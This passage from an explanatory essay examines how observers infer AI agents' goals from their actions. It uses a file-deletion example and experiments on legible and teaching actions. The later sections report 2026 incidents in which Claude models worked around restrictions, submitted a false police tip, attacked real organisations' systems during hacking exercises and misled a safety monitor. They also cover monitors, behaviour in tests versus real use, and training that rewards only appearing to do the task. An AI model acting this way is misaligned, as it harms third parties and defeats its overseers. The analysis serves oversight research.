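| First command | Likelihood if archiving | Likelihood if deleting | P(delete) afterwards | Operations in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the files | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |
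| Find the files and move them to the bin | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 3 |

For the second command, the calculation is 0.18 × 0.3 / (0.18 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7) = 0.79. Like the robot's outward swing, the move to the bin is a less likely start than the plain search under either reading, but it is nine times as likely under one reading as under the other. The quick plan becomes just as clear when the agent erases the files, but by then the user can't stop it. If the legibility score counts only the moment before the irreversible step, the quick plan scores 0.30 and the slower one 0.79.

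Whether the extra operation is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong and whether anyone is watching. Suppose each operation carries a penalty of 1, wrongly erasing the files carries a penalty of 100, and asking a question instead carries a penalty of 5 for the user. Suppose also that the user has a 50% chance of noticing the move to the bin in time. If the agent is 80% sure of its reading, the bin plan, which takes three operations, has an expected penalty of 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 13. This calculation leaves out the small penalties for waiting and for correcting a mistake.

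| Plan | Expected cost, agent 80% sure | Expected cost, agent 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Erase at once | 22 | 7 |
| Use the recycle bin | 13 | 5.5 |
| Ask first | 7 | 7 |

An agent that has real doubts should ask. At 80% confidence, the bin plan is better than asking only if the user would catch a mistake more than four times in five. When the agent is nearly sure, the bin plan is better, because a question would usually interrupt the user needlessly. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a simpler rule for checking what users claim about their records. The agent looks the record up if a read-only call can settle the matter, and asks the user if none can. No lookup can settle what the user meant by "clear out", so under that rule the agent would ask here, however confident it was.

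The bin plan saves nothing if nobody looks during the ten minutes. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine this. The true share is probably lower, since people rarely report harm they haven't noticed. A longer wait would help, and in this example the wait matters as much as the signal. The bin keeps the mistake reversible, and seeing the agent use it gives the user a reason to intervene.

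The agent doesn't need this detour if it has interpreted the request as archiving the files, because a user who wanted them gone can delete the archive later. A robot choosing between two bottles had equal reason to make either choice clear, but a software agent should take its extra steps when a wrong interpretation would do lasting damage.

Zhong and colleagues propose making changes reversible whatever plan the agent follows, using a file system that holds the changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the system held the changes in the other three for the user to reject. The success rate on 112 routine tasks stayed at 99%. The agent could then take the quick route, and the user would still see the planned deletion before it became final. But a file system can't undo a sent email or a payment, so actions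 that reveal the agent's task would still be useful in those cases.

A software agent can also use words with very little effort. It could save its search results as "files to delete", which would show how it had interpreted its task without adding a step. That label is a written message, and it is preferable for the same reason that text was preferable to body language in the robot experiments.

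### Following the usual procedure

A user who already knows that the agent is deleting files will probably expect a search and then an erase command, so an agent that does this is predictable. The legible agent's detour through the bin may puzzle the same user, who sees no reason for the delay.

To test legibility, a researcher would hide the agent's reading of the task and ask people to infer it from the first calls. To test predictability, the researcher would reveal the reading and ask people to guess the next call. Lepers and colleagues score this kind of predictability by the probability that an observer's best guess is wrong. If people who have seen the search always guess "erase", the quick agent's penalty at that step is 0, while an agent that moves the files to the bin after searching has a penalty of 1.

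A good procedure can make an agent both predictable and legible. If everyone in a company starts an archiving job by creating a dated folder, an agent that does the same shows with its first call how it has interpreted the task. But the user has to know the procedure, and agents don't necessarily work the way people do. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) found that agents often shared people's main goal in a task but differed in the additional goals they pursued along the way. An agent that used a screen reader ended 76.7% of its recorded sessions with the most common human final goal. It pursued an average of 1.17 goals per session, compared with about 1.5 for people. A user might therefore predict the agent's final goal but not its next step.

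### Demonstrating in order to teach

People already choose actions to inform others when they teach. A cook who is showing someone how to prepare chicken may wash their hands with deliberate care, so that the learner notices. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled this behaviour in work they first presented in 2016. Their teacher chooses a demonstration according to what an observer would infer from it:

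P(demonstration | goal) ∝ P(observer infers goal | demonstration)^α

The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations. As in the legibility model, the observer assumes the teacher is only doing the task.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right one, while others, the demonstrators, knew that a partner would watch their moves and that their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. The model predicted that demonstrators would take more revealing routes to two of the goals, which came up two or three times each. They did so 1.82 times per goal on average, compared with 1.05 for people only doing the task (p < .001).

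In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid where some tile colours lost them points. Demonstrators walked over several kinds of safe tile and revisited squares (1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the other group). A standard learning algorithm inferred the tiles' values better from the demonstrators' paths, even though it treated the paths as ordinary attempts at the task. The planners described earlier also repeated actions when the penalty for extra steps was small. Here the extra steps lost no points, and both groups earned about the same. People evidently signal when they lose little by it, but the experiment doesn't show how much they would give up to do so.

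*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quantifies how much payoff a human gives up to teach a robot. In its game, the human knows what each outcome is worth and the robot doesn't, but both receive the human's payoff. In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

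Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to a person and a paperclip 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. A robot that assumes the person is working this way would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

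The researchers also simulated a navigation task with 500 different sets of preferences. Demonstrations designed to instruct the robot worked better than efficient ones on every measure. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger versions of the game and found that the human still taught and that the robot did better when it interpreted the human's actions as teaching. Calculating the best strategy takes a lot of computation, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still describes it as impractical during a live interaction.

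In these games, only the human has something to reveal. In the file-clearing example, both sides do, because the agent knows how it interpreted the request and the user knows what they meant. Moving the files to the bin is therefore partly a way to check the agent's interpretation, which the user can reject by stepping in. If the user doesn't step in, the agent can treat that as approval only if the user was watching.

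### Experiments with language-model agents

Very few experiments have tested whether language-model agents can choose actions that reveal how they interpret a request. The closest evidence comes from games between agents. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a picture of the choice between a clear signal that requires a sacrifice and one that requires none but may mean nothing.

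The first agent sees a cat or a dog, and its partner has to name the animal. The pair gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first agent can give up 5 points to remove a wall, which lets its partner see the animal, or switch a light on or off without losing points. The agents have not agreed on what the light means. If the partner always guesses and is equally likely to interpret the light either way, using it earns 0 points on average, while removing the wall guarantees a net gain of 5.

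Over 100 trials, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was a copy of itself, it did so only about 5% of the time. In that condition, it nearly always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw, so the light carried almost no information even for a copy. In another test, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and each model described its own choice as natural in its reasoning.

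The agents consistently removed the wall when they were told to avoid arbitrary conventions. Newer models did not reliably solve the problem without help. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reveal the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol revealed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

The agents in this game revealed a fact rather than a goal, and their partners were other models. Still, an agent that overestimates how obvious its signals are to other models could do the same with a user. It might treat a plain file search as enough to reveal its task because it has already planned its next step.

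Some results are more encouraging. In a game where the meaning of a hint followed from its content, agents did as well as people. In another, they found "self-explaining deviations", Hayler and colleagues' term for unusual actions that lead a partner to work out the reason for them. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods missed these solutions. Such deviations are quite close to legible actions, and the results suggest that agents should use actions with a familiar meaning. For example, people already associate a recycle bin with deletion, but have no reason to associate a light with a cat or a dog.

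Actions can also leave agents stuck in a misunderstanding. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes a repeated game in which two agents copied each other's previous moves but fell out of step, so one cooperated again just as the other retaliated. By round 20, both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and neither cooperated again through round 30. In a game with messages, two agents also stopped cooperating but recovered after two rounds by stating their intentions. Each example is a single game, so they don't show how common the problem is.

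*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) notes that language-model agents working together in physical or simulated spaces often repeat each other's tasks. It cites earlier evidence that knowing a partner's intent can improve efficiency under central control. However, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the shorthand agents develop to coordinate efficiently can be harder for people to read.

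Research on agents and users has mostly studied when an agent should ask or refuse. Liu and colleagues gave 17 models pairs of tasks, one clear and one with a problem that should have made the agent refuse or ask. When the problem was an ambiguous action, the models handled both versions correctly in 19% to 53% of pairs. In one task with contradictory instructions, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out the contradiction. The models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since surpassed.

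These failures show why early signals could be useful, but the benchmark gives no credit for them. An agent that moved the files to the bin, waited and carried on would fail, because an agent passes only if it ends with a refusal or a question. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to testing such signals, with a robot controlled by language models. In one condition the robot confirms its interpretation before acting, and in another it starts acting while it talks, sometimes on a wrong interpretation. This compares asking with acting, but the robot doesn't choose its actions to make its interpretation clear.

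A direct test would use the same ambiguous request with three groups of users. One group would see the agent make an efficient sequence of calls, another would see a revealing sequence, and the third would get a clarifying question. The agent would have to run at its normal speed while users did other work, since a revealing action helps only if someone notices it in time. The researchers could then count the mistakes each group prevented and measure how much of the users' time that took.

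## When actions are good evidence of an AI agent's purpose

Most software agents don't choose their actions to make their goals clear, so people have to infer those goals from the record. Formulas for goal inference understate the difficulty because they assume that the agent's real goal is among the candidates, that the agent pursues it fairly efficiently, that it isn't trying to mislead anyone, and that it behaves the same way when nobody is watching. Several incidents in 2026 involving Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, show how each assumption can fail or be hard to check.

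### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, but the page described no suspect.

Anyone who saw only the form would probably have suspected a confused witness, a hoaxer or a spammer. They would hardly have guessed that Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

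The model's instructions make it much easier to explain why it sent a tip. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. Sending a tip is an obvious example task on a page with a tip form, so the model was probably just doing the exercise. Its actions don't show whether it understood that a detective might read the tip.

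Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and three other kinds of unintended action. The table gives one example of each, based partly on a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*.

| What Claude did | What it was probably trying to do | What the actions leave open |
|---|---|---|
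| Used a software flaw to run a calculation on a university's server | Finish a scientific analysis | Whether it realised it needed permission |
| Sent the police tip | Carry out an example task | Whether it realised the form was in real use |
| Used an access token it found on a local government's map site | Get data for its task | Whether it saw the token as an access control |
| Used a link shortener to avoid a limit on the length of web addresses | Open a page | Whether it saw the limit as a rule or a technical obstacle |

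Park points out that all these actions were aimed at finishing the task. Anthropic calls most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The records support that description well, but it doesn't explain why Claude persisted. A model might not notice the restriction, might think it doesn't apply, or might recognise it and put the task first. Developers would need a different fix for each of these causes.

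We also can't tell from these cases how often Claude does this. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, so even very rare actions will turn up, and its investigators were searching for unintended actions. The report is consistent with Claude nearly always stopping when it meets a restriction.

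Anthropic's investigators had the instructions, so they had a better list of candidate goals than the police. But the investigators, too, could only compare explanations they had thought of, so an observer needs something like the unknown-model hypothesis.

### Goals and mistakes

Suppose the agent in the earlier file-clearing example deletes the files. Each row of this table explains its choice completely.

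| Value of deleting | Value of archiving | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the highest value |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the lowest value |
| 0 | 0 | Always deletes, whatever the values |

These are small versions of three explanations in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper uses "planner" to mean whatever turns an agent's values into actions, including all its biases and errors. It proves that any behaviour is compatible with any values, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the values are.

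Watching the agent for longer can't distinguish the two explanations. The second reverses both the values and the way of choosing, so it predicts the same action as the first in every situation. The exponential model has the same ambiguity because it makes a trajectory's probability proportional to exp(−λ*C*), which doesn't change if λ and *C* both switch sign. The model avoids this by requiring λ to be positive, an assumption about the agent that no amount of data could establish.

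Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out an agent that seeks out its worst option, even if that idea seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing the signs adds very little to the program, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. A realistic account of a person, with all their particular biases, is likely to be longer than one in which they value nothing or value exactly what they happened to do, so a preference for simplicity doesn't lead to the realistic account. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language, but it is hard to see which reasonable language would avoid the problem.

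The consequences could be serious when a machine infers someone's goals from their behaviour and then tries to serve them. Without assumptions about how the person plans, whatever the machine does will fall short of the best result under some possible set of values, by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

When an AI agent deletes a user's files, it may have meant to delete them, or it may have meant to archive them and made a mistake. To judge which is more likely, an observer needs to know how often the agent makes such mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent in a thousand aims to delete files that its user wants to keep, and always does so. If the other agents delete files by mistake in 2% of such jobs, a deletion raises the probability of a deliberate purpose to only 5%. If they make that mistake once in 10,000 jobs, the same deletion raises it to 91%. A destructive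 act is therefore much stronger evidence of a deliberate purpose when the agent is reliable than when it is error-prone. The observer still has to assume that the error rate measured on other jobs applies to this one.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model, to walk to a goal square on a grid. The model could see the whole grid, but a smaller share of its steps were optimal when the grid was larger or had more walls. Its assigned goal was the same throughout, so an observer who took the wasted steps as a sign of a weaker purpose would have been wrong.

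In another version, the grid contained a key but no door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key on 17% of trips, and 75% of its wasteful steps were towards the key. An observer could reasonably infer that the agent wanted the key, but the same path could result from the agent wrongly thinking it would need the key, since the instructions explained what keys were for.

The researchers also reflected and rotated the grids and swapped the start with the goal. The agent's performance didn't change significantly, which suggests that it was following the goal rather than a habit such as drifting to the right. Observers can learn much more by changing the scene like this than by watching the same scene again. In principle, such experiments can identify a goal completely, but only if the observer sees everything and the agent pursues the goal perfectly in every new environment.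 Arghal and colleagues think language-model agents are unlikely to meet those conditions.

*Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) discusses a wave of complaints that Claude was secretly sabotaging people's projects, especially in machine learning. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, it said it had limited the model's progress in some areas of AI development, where the model performed at about the level of the older Opus 5.5. Someone who expected the new model's usual standard could easily mistake this weaker performance for sabotage.

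The suspicion had some basis, though. Anthropic had earlier built safeguards into Fable 5 that made it less effective at such work without telling the user, and dropped the policy after criticism. In that case the poor work served the company's purpose, not the model's. A user could test the limited-ability explanation by giving Opus 5.5 the same tasks. If Fable 5.2 did much worse, the announced limit couldn't be the whole explanation. Asking the model is less useful because, as Breunig points out, its apology isn't evidence of anything.

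### Checking an agent's account of itself

A robot can mislead an observer by feinting, and a software agent may also be able to change the record of its actions. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic presents case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. An observer should therefore prefer logs that the agent can't edit. Even an accurate log usually contains text the agent wrote, including its reasoning before each action.

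In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available. In their reasoning, the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In a follow-up in September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

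By then the company had tested whether the model attacked because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation. Its researchers restarted a model partway through an incident, edited the evidence it saw, and checked whether its actions changed. If the mistaken belief had caused the attack, evidence against a simulation should have stopped it. Clearer evidence made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions stayed much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So the stated belief can't fully explain the attack, though it may have played some part.

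Claude Opus 4.7 responded differently. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This makes it more likely that the model had mistakenly thought it had permission.

Restarting a model can also show that an observer has read too much into one run. A third model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the systems as real, which an observer could take as a sign of good intentions. When the researchers restarted it from points in the transcript, it continued the attack most of the time.

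Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of these incidents and no attempt to hide evidence, so the agents' immediate purpose is fairly clear. It's much less clear how much the models cared whether they harmed others, which an observer needs to know to predict what they would do with a different task.

### How accurately observers infer goals

Few studies have measured how accurately an observer can name a language-model agent's goal from its actions, or how much the agent's written reasoning improves the guess. Some related work uses language models as the observers.

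In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model is given moves in a block-stacking problem and compares a list of possible goals. In one example, the moves put block A on S and C on A, and the model correctly chose the goal that included both. In other examples, it narrowed 21 goals to eight, or rated every goal equally likely after a single move. Once, it worked out a possible way to shorten the list but still selected every goal.

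These examples don't give an accuracy rate, and an undecided answer isn't necessarily a failure, because an opening move may suit many goals equally well. For example, an agent might search for a file in order to archive it or delete it. To score an observer fairly, researchers would have to calculate how much the moves reveal, then check whether the observer's confidence matches. Block-stacking is also an easy setting, because the observer gets a list of goals and each move has a known effect.

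The closest evidence on written reasoning comes from Anthropic's tests of its monitors, programs that look for dangerous behaviour. One kind of monitor checked the models' reasoning for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated, but it caught the others. The classifiers that screen hacking requests for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and those that screen autonomous actions in Anthropic's coding products would have blocked two. There were too few incidents to show which monitor is best. The monitors also differed in other ways, so the tests don't cleanly compare actions alone with actions plus reasoning.

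In a related test, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident. An observer who reads the model's reasoning first may pick up the same bias.

The reasoning is also useful evidence, because Opus 4.7's actions alone could hardly have shown that it had recognised a real company and still thought the attack was part of the exercise. Its reasoning suggested that explanation, and the reruns then supported it. It might be best for an observer to judge the actions first, then read the reasoning for explanations to test.

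Sometimes there is no need to infer an agent's purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. The classifier would block the attempt whether the agent was curious or malicious.

### From tests to ordinary use

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a harmful action, and its later runs are like the tests, we can be 95% confident that it causes harm in fewer than about 1% of them. But if the agent can tell when it is being tested, we may learn little from the result about how it acts the rest of the time. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with other goals might behave well in a test, or fail one on purpose, to serve those goals.

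Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answers. It gave these answers after it had acted, so they don't prove that it acts differently when unwatched, but they are a good reason to check.

Rerunning an incident as a test doesn't establish an agent's purpose. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but the test doesn't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

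Tests can also make an agent look worse than it usually is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute had asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. That 21% rate doesn't apply to ordinary requests, such as help with a spreadsheet. But persistence also occurs in ordinary tasks, such as the web searches and form-filling in the October cases.

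Reviewing transcripts afterwards catches behaviour that nobody was watching, but only if the review includes the transcripts where it happened. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and left out a set that contained a fourth break-in. A later scan of about 481 million found all four and no others as serious. Most of the material Anthropic lists for that scan came from testing and training, so the scan is weaker evidence about what customers' agents do.

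### Rewarding an agent for being understood

If agents are hard to read, a developer could try training them to be clearer. After each run, an observer model would predict the agent's task from its actions, and the agent would get more reward when the prediction was right. This turns legible planning into a training method, but a robot's designer gives the planner its true goal, while a trainer knows only which task they assigned. The training therefore rewards looking as if the agent is doing that task. An agent with another aim can get as much reward by imitating the task while its actions are being judged as an agent really doing the task can get by being clear.

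The tea experiment showed that optimising against an observer model can make a robot's actions clearer to people. But such optimisation has also exploited errors in the model, as when a simulated robot kept its next action predictable by never finishing its task. A more capable agent can search through more behaviours, so it is more likely to find ones the model gets wrong.

For language models, the evidence is less direct. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation it had kept out of training. This suggests that training can improve how a model handles evidence, although it doesn't test the effect of rewarding a model for being understood. There is also evidence for the worse outcome. Park explains that when training accidentally rewards a workaround, the model learns it and may use it elsewhere. Mythos 5 misled a monitor, and if a trainer had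 used that monitor's verdict as a reward, training would have reinforced the misleading reasoning.

A high score from the observer model used in training can't tell these outcomes apart, since both produce one. Other tests could:

| Test | If the agent has become clearer | If it has learned to satisfy the model |
|---|---|---|
| Show its actions to people and to models not used in training | They infer the task well too | They do much worse |
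| Change the task but keep the setting | Its early actions change to suit the new task | It keeps giving the old signals |
| Follow the run after the observer has given its score | The result matches the inferred task | The result often doesn't match |

A developer could also switch the observer off, but would need to interpret the result carefully. People stop exaggerating their movements once a partner has the information, and a clear agent might reasonably stop signaling when nobody needs the signals, though it should still do the same task.
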